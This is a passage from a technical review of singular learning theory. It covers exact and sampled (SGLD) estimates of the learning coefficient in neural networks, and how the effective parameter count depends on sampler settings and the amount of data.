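The earlier network with 3 inputs, 2 hidden units and 10 outputs has 26 weights. If the target needs both hidden units, the effective count depends on the activation function. When the activation function squares its input, the only continuous symmetries are the rescalings of the two units, so the count is 26 − 2 = 24. Without an activation function, we can mix the two units with any invertible 2 × 2 matrix, which gives four independent symmetries and a count of 26 − 4 = 22.

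If the rank drops at some parameter that reproduces the target, λ is lower. In the network f(x) = baʲxʲ, where j is at least 2, the two weights have one rescaling symmetry. For every non-zero target the effective count is 1, as predicted by subtracting the one symmetry from the two weights. For a target of zero it is 1/j, because the function depends on a only through aʲ, which stays very small when a is near zero. The functions this network can compute form a straight line on which zero is an ordinary point, so the lower count can't be determined from the shape of that set.

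Networks with only two parameters need no such condition on the rank. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* calculates λ for polynomial networks that reuse the same two weights. Its algorithm searches for coordinates in which Varchenko's graphical rule gives the right answer, and it always finishes because it detects the cases in which the older search would go on forever. In some of these networks, λ falls as layers are added, as it does in linear networks. For shallow networks, the exact calculation is faster than estimating λ by sampling.

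### Features in superposition

Counting dimensions also gives exact values for a small ReLU network used to study superposition, the representation of more features than a network has dimensions. The network compresses six features into two hidden numbers and is trained to reconstruct them. Its output is ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where W is a 2 × 6 matrix and b contains six biases, so it has 18 parameters. Each input has exactly one active feature, with a random value between 0 and 1.

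Each column of W is a point in the plane that represents one feature. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, prove that the gradient of the loss is zero when the columns form certain regular polygons. They compare three of these arrangements:

| Arrangement | Loss | λ | Effective count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, sixth bias negative | 0.06874 | 7 | 14 |
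| Pentagon, sixth bias positive | 0.06180 | 8.5 | 17 |
| Hexagon | 0.04819 | 8.5 | 17 |

In the hexagon, the only free direction is rotation, so 17 of the 18 parameters are constrained. The pentagon represents five features. The sixth feature's column is zero and its bias is negative, so its ReLU outputs zero. Small changes to the column's two entries and to the bias leave the outputs the same, which adds three free directions. Representing the sixth feature therefore constrains three more parameters and raises λ by 1.5.

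The second row shows that the count depends on more than the number of represented features. The sixth column is again zero, but the bias is 1/12, so the network always outputs the sixth feature's average value, which is the best constant estimate. Because the ReLU is now on, changing the column or the bias changes the output, and all three parameters are constrained. This arrangement has the same λ as the hexagon, although it represents one fewer feature and has a higher loss.

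Chen and colleagues had to treat the square arrangements separately. The loss has a kink there because some ReLUs are exactly at their switching point, so the usual theory for analytic losses does not apply.

### What blocks exact values for practical networks

Aoyagi explains why the singularities of neural network losses are especially hard to resolve. The minima form curves and surfaces instead of isolated points, and terms cancel in ways the graphical rule does not account for. The loss also depends on the target's own weights, so a proof must cover a whole family of polynomials.

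Existing results in algebraic geometry are of limited help because most concern complex numbers. The complex version of the coefficient for a single function never exceeds 1, but the real version can be much larger, as the values in this section show. Mathematicians therefore cannot simply look up the coefficient for a loss function.

The methods that avoid these difficulties do not scale to large networks. The exact algorithm handles only two parameters. Kurumadani's bounds apply to networks with one hidden layer, and extending them to deeper networks remains an open problem. The theorem for deep linear networks covers networks of any depth and width, but it relies on the whole network being a product of matrices, and an activation function between the layers removes that structure.

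Better algebra alone would not give an exact count for a practical network. All the exact formulas here start from a known target or a known input distribution, and most also assume that the network can represent the target perfectly. Nobody has a formula for the distribution of photographs or written text, so nobody can write down the population loss whose singularities would have to be resolved. Lau and colleagues therefore have no true value of λ to check their estimates against for the image classifier ResNet18. They compare the estimates only with one another, changing one training setting at a time.

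## How the count is estimated in large networks

We can compute a trained network's loss on its data at any weights, even without a formula for the population loss. Lau and colleagues introduced an estimator that perturbs the trained weights at random, measures the average rise in loss, and converts it into an estimate of λ.

### From an average loss to λ

Suppose we draw parameters near a minimum w* at random, with a probability density proportional to e^(−tK(w)). The larger t is, the more the density favours parameters with low excess loss. Its total,

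Z(t) = ∫ e^(−tK(w)) dw,

is the integral from the free energy calculation with t in place of n. Differentiating log Z with respect to t brings down a factor of −K, so the average excess loss of the drawn parameters is −d(log Z)/dt. For large t, Z is proportional to t^(−λ)(log t)^(m−1), which gives

t × average excess loss ≈ λ − (m − 1)/log t.

The last term goes to zero as t grows, so multiplying the average excess loss by t gives λ in the limit. Lau and colleagues use t = nβ with β = 1/log n, and replace the population loss with the training loss L_n:

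λ̂ = nβ × (average of L_n over the drawn parameters − L_n(w*)).

We can check the formula on a quadratic loss, ½(μ₁u₁² + … + μ_d u_d²). Along axis i, the density is a bell curve with variance 1/(tμᵢ), so ½μᵢuᵢ² is 1/(2t) on average. Multiplying by t gives ½ for every constrained direction, whatever its eigenvalue. A steep direction allows smaller perturbations than a shallow one, but both raise the loss by the same amount on average. A free direction adds nothing, so a higher average loss means more constrained directions. A direction in which the loss rises as u⁴ adds ¼.

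The choice of β limits the effect of sampling noise on the estimate. In a regular model with d parameters that can represent the truth, the training loss at the population minimum is about d/(2n) above its lowest value, because the parameters with the lowest training loss fit some of the noise. The average loss of the drawn parameters is d/(2nβ) above that lowest value. Subtracting the loss at the population minimum from this average and multiplying by nβ gives (d/2)(1 − β), while the correct value is d/2. The estimate would therefore be zero on average at β = 1, but it is only 11% too low at β = 1/log n with 10,000 data points. For singular models, Watanabe proved that the average of nL_n at β = 1/log n matches the free energy in its leading terms.

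In practice, w* usually comes from training on the same data, so the estimate uses the data twice. Lau and colleagues looked for an adverse effect of this in their tests and found none. The term with m can cause a larger error. For the cross inside the square from −1 to 1, with 10,000 data points and perfect sampling of the population loss, the estimate is 0.39 instead of 0.5.

### The pull towards the starting point

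To measure a local coefficient, the perturbed weights have to stay near w*. Lau and colleagues add a term to the exponent that pulls them back, so the density is proportional to

exp(−nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²),

where γ sets the strength of the pull. They conjecture that under suitable conditions on γ this soft boundary leads to the same coefficient as a small ball around w*, but have not proved it.

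On a quadratic loss, the pull has a simple effect. The variance along axis i becomes 1/(nβμᵢ + γ), so the direction contributes

½ μᵢ/(μᵢ + α), with α = γ/(nβ).

This is half its share in MacKay's soft count, so 2λ̂ equals the soft count. With 60,000 data points and γ = 100, α is 0.018, and any direction with a smaller eigenvalue contributes less than half its full amount. If the eigenvalues are spread smoothly over many orders of magnitude, as in the recurrent networks that Huang and colleagues trained, the estimate depends on γ. Unlike the soft count, the sampling estimate also depends on fourth-order and higher terms.

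### The algorithm

A large network has too many weights for us to draw from this density directly. Lau and colleagues instead use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a method that Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh published in 2011. It resembles ordinary training with added noise:

1. Start at the trained weights w* and record the loss there.
2. Pick a random batch of training examples and compute the loss L_m and its gradient on that batch.
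3. Move the weights by −(ε/2)[nβ∇L_m(w) + γ(w − w*)], where ε is the step size, and add Gaussian noise with variance ε to every weight.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thousands of times, recording the batch loss each time.
5. Discard the losses from the first part of the run, called the burn-in, during which the loss is still rising.
6. Average the remaining losses, subtract the loss at w* and multiply by nβ.

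Each step takes about as much computation as a step of training. Lau and colleagues checked whether small batches distort the estimate by comparing this method with a slower sampler that uses the whole data set at every step. The two gave matching estimates for a small ReLU network at every data size from 100 to 100,000.

The user has to choose the step size, the strength of the pull, the batch size, the number of steps and the length of the burn-in. Lau and colleagues consider the step size the most important. On a quadratic loss with full gradients and negligible pull, direction i contributes

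½ / (1 − εnβμᵢ/4)

once the run has settled, so a larger step size gives a larger overestimate. For example, with a million data points and ε = 5 × 10⁻⁸, a direction with eigenvalue 553 counts double, and any eigenvalue above about 1,105 makes the weights diverge. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) lists the size of this bias as an open question for singular losses.

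Small steps cause the opposite error, because the sampler takes a long time to spread out along directions with small eigenvalues. With the same settings, the variance along a direction with eigenvalue 0.0055 reaches only 63% of its eventual value after 50,000 steps. A run of this length can therefore handle eigenvalues that differ by a factor of about 200,000, far less than the nine orders of magnitude in the recurrent networks.

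Lau and colleagues recommend two checks. First, the recorded loss must be flat after the burn-in, because even a slow rise can mean a serious underestimate. The second check uses the acceptance probability from an exact sampler, which measures the numerical error of each step. This probability should average between 0.90 and 0.95, and if it is lower, the steps should be smaller (the paper states this adjustment backwards). A negative estimate means that the sampled weights reached a region with lower loss than w*. A stronger pull toward w* can prevent this, but too strong a pull hides the shape of the loss.

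Settings that work for one network may not work for another. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025), five experiments needed step sizes ranging from 0.00001 to 0.003 to remain numerically stable.

### Tests against exact values

Researchers can check the estimates at realistic sizes on deep linear networks, because Aoyagi's theorem gives the exact global coefficient of these networks. Lau and colleagues randomly generated several hundred of them, with about 1,000 to 100 million parameters each. The estimates closely matched the exact values over the whole range, and they remained accurate when the starting point came from training instead of an exact minimum.

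The largest networks needed a step size 25 times smaller than the smallest networks did, and five times as many steps. They were also harder to sample, and the results include only 54 runs at the largest size. At their step size of 2 × 10⁻⁸, 50,000 steps of noise move a weight only about 0.03 along a free direction, while the pull alone would let it move about 1. How far the weights could move in these directions therefore depended on the length of the run and very little on the pull.

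Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, point out that the "exact" values in this test were only lower bounds. Aoyagi's formula gives the global coefficient, but Lau and colleagues started from randomly generated minima, whose local coefficients may be higher. Hitchcock and Hoogland instead constructed minima whose local coefficients they could calculate. Some were the most degenerate minima, in networks of up to about 100 million parameters. Others were more typical, but calculating their coefficients was so slow that these networks had at most about 10,000 parameters.

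One study compared five samplers, using 50,000 steps per run and discarding the first 90%. Every sampler had an average error near zero at some step size when tested at the most degenerate minima of networks with 10 million parameters. But many plain SGLD runs diverged at the step sizes that gave accurate averages. Two versions of SGLD that adapt the step size to each weight gave the best results. One of them uses RMSProp, which divides each weight's step by a running measure of its recent gradients. Both versions were accurate over a wider range of step sizes, varied less between runs, and more often ranked the networks correctly by complexity.

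Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer the RMSProp version because its failures are obvious. When the step size is too large, it returns estimates far above the possible maximum of d/2, or no number, whereas plain SGLD can return a plausible but wrong value. The same difference appeared for attention heads in a small language model, where the RMSProp version gave more consistent curves over training, although no exact values exist for comparison.

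Both adaptive versions of SGLD systematically overestimated λ at the typical minima of small networks, and Hitchcock and Hoogland could not explain why. Plain SGLD was accurate there but underestimated λ at the most degenerate minima. When researchers compare checkpoints from a single training run, a change in degeneracy can therefore change the sampler's error as well as λ itself.

No theorem guarantees that these samplers work on such losses. Existing proofs assume that the gradient grows at most in proportion to the distance from the minimum. In a linear network with N layers, the loss is a polynomial of degree 2N, so the assumption fails for every N above 1. Some related methods provably diverge under these conditions if they run long enough. Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore treat the samplers' accuracy in short runs near a minimum as something observed but not explained.

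Linear networks also do not test every kind of degeneracy. Their λ is always half the number of independent constraints that define the largest nearby family of minima. In the tanh network with 128 hidden units that learns the zero function, every such family has 128 constraints, but λ at the origin is 5.65 rather than half of that, 64. We can't infer from a sampler's accuracy on linear networks whether it would find the lower value.

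Linear networks are useful for choosing sampler settings. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) selects settings by matching estimates to exact values in a linear network, then uses those settings for other measurements on the same network. It also finds that the RMSProp version of SGLD works better than plain SGLD.

### Image classifiers and language models

Lau and colleagues tested how training affects the estimate for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They varied one training setting at a time and repeated each run with five random seeds:

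| Setting | Range | Change that lowered the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.005 to 0.2 | Higher |
| Batch size | 16 to 1,024 | Smaller |
| Momentum | 0 to 0.9 | Higher |

The changes that lowered the estimate also raised accuracy on new images. The training loss fell to zero in most runs, so it could not be used to tell them apart. An explicit penalty on large weights also lowered the estimate.

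These results fit the idea that common training practices favour simpler networks, but they do not establish that λ itself changed. Lau and colleagues used the same sampler settings for every run in a set, which makes the estimates comparable. With fixed settings, though, the estimate also depends on the sizes of the eigenvalues, as the quadratic calculation shows. A higher learning rate could lower the estimate by reducing curvature, even if the loss constrained just as many directions. Lau and colleagues also removed the few runs that diverged or gave negative values.

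In other experiments, the estimates were much smaller than the number of weights. For a ReLU network with 1,863,690 parameters trained on handwritten digits, λ̂ was around 1,000, or about 2,000 effective parameters. It varied little over 80 training runs. It was lower when the network was trained with entropy-SGD, an optimiser designed to seek wide regions of low loss. Each of these runs used only 400 sampling steps and a strong pull of γ = 100, so the estimate probably leaves out many weakly constrained directions. The estimate was also small and stable over ten training runs of a language model with 3.4 million parameters.

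Training ResNet18 and estimating λ at regular intervals took an average of 88 minutes on one graphics processor. Researchers now run the same kind of sampler on much larger models. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) uses the RMSProp version on Gemma 2 9B, a language model with about nine billion parameters, to measure how the model responds to changes in its data. This shows that the sampling is feasible at that size, but does not test whether estimates of λ are accurate.

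### Compression

A network with few effective parameters should tolerate coarse rounding of its weights. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* uses this idea to check estimates in language models whose true λ is unknown. If we round all d weights to a grid with spacing h, each grid cell has volume h^d. Setting this equal to the low-loss volume, which is roughly ε^λ, gives h = ε^(λ/d). Each weight then needs about

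(λ/d) log₂(1/ε)

bits, so a network with a higher λ should need finer rounding.

The paper tests this on models with up to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of language models with public training checkpoints. For each checkpoint, it finds the smallest number of grid levels that keeps the rise in loss below 0.5. Over a large part of training, this number increased linearly with the estimated λ, with an R² of 0.98 for the models shown. Other tolerances gave similar results.

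The close fit is encouraging evidence that the estimates measure something real in large models, but it is weaker evidence than it appears, because both quantities rose during training and any two steadily rising quantities are strongly correlated. The fit also leaves out some checkpoints.

The volume argument does not apply directly to rounding on a uniform grid. For the loss K = x² with a free second weight y, λ is ½ and the formula gives a spacing of ε^(1/4). But keeping the loss below ε requires a spacing of order ε^(1/2), because a cell can have a small enough volume and still be too wide in the x direction. The paper describes the argument as less formal than its main theorem, which concerns the best possible code and not a particular rounding method. The main limitations it lists are that the estimates are sensitive to sampler settings and probably differ from the true values.

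### Grokking

In grokking, a network fits its training data early but predicts new data badly for a long time, then improves abruptly. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) explains this as a move from a memorising solution with a high λ to a generalising solution with a lower one.

They study addition modulo a prime p, in which the sum wraps around to zero at p. Their network has 2p inputs, p outputs and K hidden units that square their inputs. At a typical solution, provided the network is not too wide,

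λ = K(3p − 1)/2.

Each hidden unit has 3p weights and one rescaling symmetry, so it adds 3p − 1 effective parameters, or 290 for p = 97. Solutions that use fewer distinct units can have a lower λ. Cullen and colleagues also derive formulas for networks early in training, when the hidden units have hardly changed, and for the structured solutions that appear later.

In experiments by Cullen and colleagues, estimates of λ from the training data tracked the onset of generalisation. This supports their account of which solution is simpler, but the theory does not predict when generalisation begins. The free energy formula compares solutions as the amount of data grows, whereas grokking happens during training on a fixed data set. They therefore use the formula to rank the solutions and treat the timing as a separate question about gradient descent.

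The estimate does not reveal grokking on every task. In *Dead-Direction Signatures*, Shirodkar and Narayanan (2026) trained 30 networks to decide whether an odd or even number of certain input bits were 1. The sampling estimate levelled off while the networks grokked. Over the same period, the smallest singular value of a hidden layer's activations, which measures how close they are to linear dependence, fell by about seven orders of magnitude.

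### Reading flat directions from spectra

Shirodkar and Narayanan use the singular values or eigenvalues of a layer's activations and gradients to detect what they call dead directions, along which the Fisher information goes to zero as the network approaches a singular minimum. If the loss rises as t^(2k) at distance t from the minimum, the outputs change as t^k and their derivatives as t^(k−1), so the Fisher information shrinks as t^(2k−2). Measuring this rate gives k. If the nearby minima form a smooth surface, it also gives the direction's contribution to λ, which is 1/(2k).

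The estimate uses three measurements at a chosen layer. The first is the smallest singular value of the activations. The other two come from the Gram matrix of the gradients passed back to the layer, and are its smallest positive eigenvalue and the logarithm of the product of all its positive eigenvalues. The logarithm can be used to count dead directions because, if r eigenvalues shrink at the same rate, it falls r times as fast as it would for one. The smallest eigenvalue falls at the same rate for any r.

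Shirodkar and Narayanan tested this prediction in linear networks with 4, 6 or 8 layers, using targets whose rank was one to four below the maximum. With two, three and four missing ranks, the slopes were on average 2.0, 3.1 and 4.0 times as steep as with one, close to the predicted 2, 3 and 4. This is a demanding test because the theory has no adjustable constant. But the method counts dead directions only in linear networks that approach the minimum in a suitable way, and it does not give λ for the whole network.

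Shirodkar and Narayanan also compared the measurements with the exact λ in reduced-rank regression, a linear network with one hidden layer. They tested 14 combinations of hidden width and target rank, all with 10 inputs and 5 outputs, for which the exact λ ranges from 9 to 25. Sampling recovered 99% of the exact λ on average, but they had used the known values to choose the sampler settings. The result therefore shows that accurate settings exist, but it doesn't show that a researcher could find them without already knowing λ.

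The rankings were less informative. Multiplying the hidden width by the target rank gave an order whose correlation with the exact order of the 14 cases was 0.99, compared with 0.98 for sampling and 0.89 to 0.98 in absolute value for the three spectral measurements. Shirodkar and Narayanan therefore treat the correlation as a basic check that any reasonable measure of capacity would pass, and rely on the slope test as evidence for their theory.

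The last comparison used small transformers trained on modular addition, with widths of 32, 64, 128 and 256. Of 120 networks, 101 grokked. The spectral measurements changed by many orders of magnitude and followed the width closely, but the sampling estimate was almost unrelated to it, with a rank correlation of −0.07. Using nine times as many sampling steps at width 128 barely reduced the variation between training runs, so short sampling runs do not explain the result.

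Nobody knows the true λ of these transformers, so this does not show that sampling failed. λ may stop rising once the network is wide enough, as it does in linear networks. An estimate that stays level as width increases could therefore be correct, and a measurement that rises with width could reflect the network's size rather than λ.

The main advantage of the spectral measurements is that they are faster than sampling, which took 4,400 forward and backward passes per checkpoint. For a network with 500 hidden units, the activation measurement was about 130 times faster, and the gradient measurements were about 300 times faster. The gradient measurements lose this advantage in very wide networks, because the time to compute all the eigenvalues grows with the cube of the width.

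## How the count depends on the amount of data

The learning coefficient describes how the low-loss volume shrinks as the tolerance ε goes to zero, a limit that no finite data set reaches. With n data points, a Bayesian learner can barely distinguish parameters whose excess losses differ by less than about 1/n. For 10,000 examples, the relevant tolerance is therefore about ε = 0.0001, and the count at that tolerance can be far from its limiting value.

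### The count at a finite tolerance

Bushnaq and colleagues drop the limit and define a coefficient for each tolerance,

λ(ε) = ε d/dε log V(ε).

The learning coefficient at noise scale ε, λ(ε), is the slope of log V against log ε, where V is the volume of parameter space with loss within ε of the minimum. The paper applies it to the behavioural loss, which compares the network with its own trained version, and calls 2λ(ε) the effective parameter count at that noise scale. It allows for noise because a trained network is usually a useful algorithm plus some noise. In transformers trained on modular addition, for example, removing certain parts improves the loss, and two networks that differ only in such parts ought to count as the same. The paper conjectures that a non-redundant description of the network, accurate up to ε, would need 2λ(ε) parameters. How to choose ε is an open problem.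 One suggestion is to train several networks on the same task from different random starting points and use the variation between them.

The paper's example has one weight and the loss K = c²w² + w⁴, where c is small. The Hessian eigenvalue is 2c², which is positive, so the limiting coefficient is 1/2. The quadratic term exceeds the quartic term only when |w| is below c, where the loss is less than 2c⁴, so the count changes at a tolerance ε of about c⁴. The paper misprints this crossover as c^(1/4), which for c = 0.01 would be 0.32 instead of 0.00000001. When ε is well above c⁴, the low-loss interval has length 2ε^(1/4) and the exponent is 1/4. When ε is well below c⁴, the length is 2ε^(1/2)/c and the exponent is 1/2.

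In between, if the interval ends at w, then

λ(ε) = (c² + w²)/(2c² + 4w²).

For c = 0.01 this gives:

| Data points n | λ at ε = 1/n | Effective count |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.251 | 0.50 |
| 1 million | 0.262 | 0.52 |
| 100 million | 0.362 | 0.72 |
| 10 billion | 0.495 | 0.99 |

At ordinary data sizes, the eigenvalue of 0.0002 has almost no effect on the count, and the weight counts as half a parameter because of its quartic term. If the quartic term were missing and w could range from −1 to 1, the same eigenvalue would start to affect the count at about 10,000 data points. With the quartic term, more data is needed because w is confined to small values, where the quadratic term is weaker.

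Each of a network's eigenvalues starts adding to the parameter count at its own data size, so the count rises gradually as the amount of data, n, grows. MacKay's soft count describes this for a quadratic loss. For the recurrent networks that Huang and colleagues trained, a quadratic approximation gives a count that keeps rising as n grows over about nine orders of magnitude, the range of the eigenvalues. In Rao's linear models, every direction is either exactly free or clearly constrained, so the count levels off at modest data sizes.

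More data can also lower the count. Suppose two minima fit equally well, and the low-loss volume is 100ε around the first and √ε around the second. At ε = 0.01 the first minimum has ten times the volume of the second, and the count for both together is 1.9. At ε = 0.000001 the ratio is reversed, and the count is 1.1.

### How output modes become visible

Dmitry Vaintrob argues in *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* that the limit can be out of reach even for a simple network whose singularity is well understood. The network is the one-input tanh network with 128 hidden units, 256 weights and no biases, and the target is zero. The inputs follow a normal distribution with variance one. The argument has four steps:

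1. Write the network's output as a sum of Hermite polynomials. There is one of each degree k, and the product of any two different ones averages to zero over normal inputs. Each polynomial is a mode of the output. The average squared output is then the sum of the modes' squared coefficients, so every mode adds its own separate term to the loss. Only odd modes appear, because tanh is an odd function.
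2. The squared coefficients shrink roughly as e^(−π√k). The rate depends on how far tanh can be extended into the complex numbers before it becomes infinite, which happens at a distance of π/2 from the real line.
3. A mode whose squared coefficient is far below 1/n has no noticeable effect on learning from n data points. Mode k therefore becomes visible when log n reaches about π√k.
4. Each visible mode imposes at most one constraint, so the effective count is at most about the number of visible odd modes, (log n)²/(2π²).

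The decay law gives these numbers, ignoring constant factors:

| Data points n | Highest visible mode | Number of visible modes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 7 | 4 |
| 1 million | 19 | 10 |
| 1 billion | 43 | 22 |

At the origin, the loss is of high order in the weights, and its many terms have very different sizes. Every Hessian eigenvalue is exactly zero there, so small nonzero eigenvalues can't explain the low count at small n.

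Vaintrob also conjectures that the count grows in proportion to (log n)² until it reaches its limit, not just that it stays below this curve. The Bayesian penalty would then grow in proportion to (log n)³, rather than log n as in Watanabe's formula. A sampling experiment in the post agrees with the conjecture, though Vaintrob warns that this kind of sampling is unreliable at fine tolerances.

If every visible mode counted as one parameter, the penalty at 10,000 data points would be (log n)³/(12π²), or about 6.6. The leading term λ log n, with the exact λ of 5.65, is 52. This is consistent with Watanabe's theorem, which guarantees only that the error stays bounded as n grows. The bound can be large, and here it would be several times the penalty itself. A Bayesian learner would also predict better than the limit suggests, with an excess error of about 0.0002 after 10,000 data points, compared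 with 0.0006 from λ/n.

### The corrected limit

In the post, the limiting λ is 64, half the number of constraints needed to set all 128 output weights to zero. Vaintrob believed that no other minima meeting at the origin lowered this value. k must reach 255 for 128 odd modes to be visible, which takes about 6 × 10²¹ data points under the decay law. The post therefore calls the necessary data set astronomically large.

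Gerraty, a doctoral student working on singular learning theory at the University of Melbourne, objected in a comment that the true λ is far below 64. Watanabe had sent Vaintrob the same correction by email. Vaintrob accepted it but replied that the main problem remained, because the penalty stays well below the limiting formula until n is large.

The size of the data set needed to reach the limit depends on the corrected value. The exact effective count is 11.3, and the eleventh and twelfth odd modes are k = 21 and k = 23. By the same decay law, they become visible at about 2 million and 3.5 million data points, so an ordinary large data set could be enough to reach the limit. But these figures are only lower estimates, because the argument rules out reaching the limit with less data without showing that this much is enough. All the coefficients come from the same weights, so holding the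 lower modes near zero also narrows the range of the higher ones, which may then need more data before they count fully.

The trade-off that determines the exact λ stops the count from rising, even though new modes keep appearing. Smaller input weights take up less volume but loosen the constraints on the output weights. Once the twelfth odd mode is visible, the looser constraints add more volume than the smaller input weights remove, so most of the low-loss volume lies at smaller input weights, where the higher modes are invisible again.

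With the correction, this network no longer needs an impossible amount of data, but a weaker version of the argument still holds. Below a few million data points, the count is lower than its limit and rises with n. Wider networks need more data to reach the limit, though the amount grows slowly with width. A network with 10,000 hidden units has a limiting count of 100, and its hundredth odd mode becomes visible at about 2 × 10¹⁹ data points. The data needed grow exponentially with the fourth root of the width, not with the number of parameters as the post suggests.

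Gerraty also disputed that the argument applies to every analytic activation function, using linear networks as a counterexample. For a fixed number of inputs and outputs, their count stops rising once the hidden layer is wide enough. With one input and one output, it is 1 at every width, because x is the only mode the network can produce. The amount of data needed therefore doesn't depend on the width. Vaintrob agreed about linear networks, and added that λ is also low for activation functions with few powers in their Taylor series. By Kurumadani's rule, for example, a network whose activation function has only the powers 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on would have at most 6.8 effective parameters at 128 units. The argument applies only to networks whose limiting count keeps growing with width and whose higher modes shrink quickly.

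### Targets that are almost singular

Vaintrob makes a related critique in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. Almost any small change to a loss function removes a singularity that does not come from the architecture. If the real loss is only approximately singular, the limiting λ is that of the real loss, not of its singular approximation.

The three-weight network with outputs abx and acx has a limiting count of 1 for a target of zero and 2 for the target (sx, 0), however small the non-zero number s is. But the losses for the two targets are hard to tell apart at tolerances well above s². With s = 0.01, the count for the second target is close to 1 for 100 data points and close to 2 for a million. For the smaller data set, the limiting count for the zero target is therefore the better approximation, even though zero isn't the true target.

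The approximation works here because there is a wide gap between 0.01 and the typical size of the weights. Vaintrob doubts that trained networks have such gaps. In their weight matrices, the i-th largest singular value falls roughly as i^(−α), with α between about 0.3 and 0.5. A linear network that learns such a matrix as a product of two others is a simplified model of LoRA, a common method for adapting language models. In this network, a singular value becomes visible when its square exceeds about 1/n, where n is the number of data points. With α = 0.4, about 18 singular values are visible at 10 data points and about 316 at 100, if the matrix is that large. The singular values never separate into large visible ones and negligible remaining ones, so no fixed λ describes how the penalty grows over this range.

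Vaintrob's other example is modular addition with squared error. Mean-field theory, a method from physics, treats each hidden unit's weights as a random draw from a common distribution. It predicts that the free energy is, to first order, proportional to the number of units, and experiments confirm this. The constant of proportionality is a numerical integral over the distribution, whereas a learning coefficient must be a rational number.

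Estimates of λ can still be useful despite these examples. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* supports their use as measurements of the heat capacity, a physical quantity that is meaningful whether or not a singularity produces it. Vaintrob objects to interpreting the estimate as a property of a singularity, but considers even that interpretation sound for highly symmetric tasks on linear networks and shallow quadratic ones, and for networks with around 20 parameters. These are also most of the cases where researchers have exact values to compare with.

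### Modes of text

The sampling estimator measures the count at a tolerance of about 1/(nβ), because it draws parameters with a density proportional to e^(−nβK). With 10,000 data points and the standard choice β = 1/log n, the tolerance is 0.0009, roughly nine times coarser than 1/n. Researchers often choose a different β because the sampler behaves better, so two estimates for the same network can differ because they refer to different tolerances.

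Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, describe β as a dial that sets the resolution. They study models that predict text, and look for modes in the data instead of in the network's output. They put the probabilities of each continuation after each context in a matrix, and use a singular value decomposition to split it into modes. Each mode pairs a pattern among contexts with a pattern among continuations, and its singular value measures its strength. Dropping the weak modes leaves a simplified distribution, which they call the effective true distribution.

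Suppose a word follows one context with probability 0.90 and another, equally common context with probability 0.89. The strong mode is the average behaviour, and the difference between the contexts is a weak mode. A model that predicts 0.895 in both cases has an excess loss of only about 0.00013, so the difference doesn't matter until there are roughly 7,500 examples.

Chen and Murfet prove that, under assumptions about how weakly the model's gradients respond to small modes, estimates of λ are insensitive to modes below a threshold that depends on the data. The estimate then describes the loss for the simplified distribution. This could help explain why estimates are often stable for trained language models, even though the theory defines λ only at a minimum of the population loss and these models are almost never at one. The model may instead be close to a minimum for the simplified distribution.

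Vaintrob disagreed when a reader suggested that this work addresses the problem with the tanh network. Chen and Murfet simplify the data and then describe the geometry of the resulting loss, so each simplified distribution still has one λ. In the tanh network, the target is already as simple as possible, but the count still changes with n. In both accounts, an estimate from a finite data set leaves out fine detail, but they differ over whether the remaining detail has the geometry of a singularity.

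### Measuring the volume itself

The count λ(ε) is the rate at which the log-volume changes with the tolerance ε, so two networks can have equal counts at ε = 0.0001 while one has a million times more low-loss volume than the other. A Bayesian comparison at a given n depends on the volume, since the penalty is about −log V(1/n). We can get the volume by adding up λ(ε) over all coarser tolerances, as Vaintrob notes, or try to measure it directly.

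*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) directly estimates the low-loss volume around a trained network, weighted by the prior. This weighted volume is the probability that parameters drawn at random from the prior give a network that behaves like the trained one. Minus the base-2 logarithm of this probability is the number of bits needed to pick out that behaviour among all parameters, so it measures complexity without taking a limit.

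A natural way to estimate the volume of the low-loss region is to move from the trained weights in random directions and measure the distance r at which the loss reaches ε. If every such line leaves the region only once, the volume is the average of r^d over all directions, times the volume of a unit ball in d dimensions. Because r is raised to the power d, a few directions with large r can dominate the average. Suppose a network has 1,000 weights, where each of the first 500 adds x² to the loss and each of the others adds 0.0001x². A typical random direction has about half its squared length in each group, so the steep group determines r. The volume calculated from this typical distance is too small by a factor of about 10⁸⁴⁹, because nearly all the volume lies along rare directions that a random sample will almost never include.

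Any practical method has to favour the shallow directions and correct for that bias. The Hessian identifies these directions for a quadratic loss, but it is not enough for curved valleys. Typical directions also give the wrong count. The distance one can move along them within the tolerance ε shrinks as √ε, which would give a count of 1,000 effective parameters at every tolerance, even when ε is so large that the shallow weights can take any value the prior allows.

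### Activation functions with a kink

Defining λ(ε) requires only the volume V(ε), but the theorem that V(ε) behaves like ε^λ(−log ε)^(m−1) assumes that the loss is analytic. ReLU has a kink at zero, so the loss of a ReLU network on a single input has kinks too. Averaging over many inputs smooths these kinks but doesn't make the loss analytic.

For example, let the network be ReLU(x + b) and the target ReLU(x), and let the inputs be distributed symmetrically around zero, with constant density p near zero. For small b, the excess loss is b²/4 + pb³/6 if b is positive and b²/4 + pb³/3 if b is negative. The third derivative jumps at b = 0, so no single Taylor series describes the loss on both sides. This doesn't change the count, because the quadratic term is the same on both sides and determines how fast the low-loss interval shrinks.

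Units that are switched off cause more serious problems. If the inputs are bounded, a unit with a sufficiently negative bias stays off for all of them, even after any small change to its weights. A network that learns the zero function can switch off its whole hidden layer this way. The minima then fill a region with positive volume, so V(ε) does not shrink to zero and the count is zero. The minima of an analytic loss can't fill such a region unless the loss is zero everywhere nearby.

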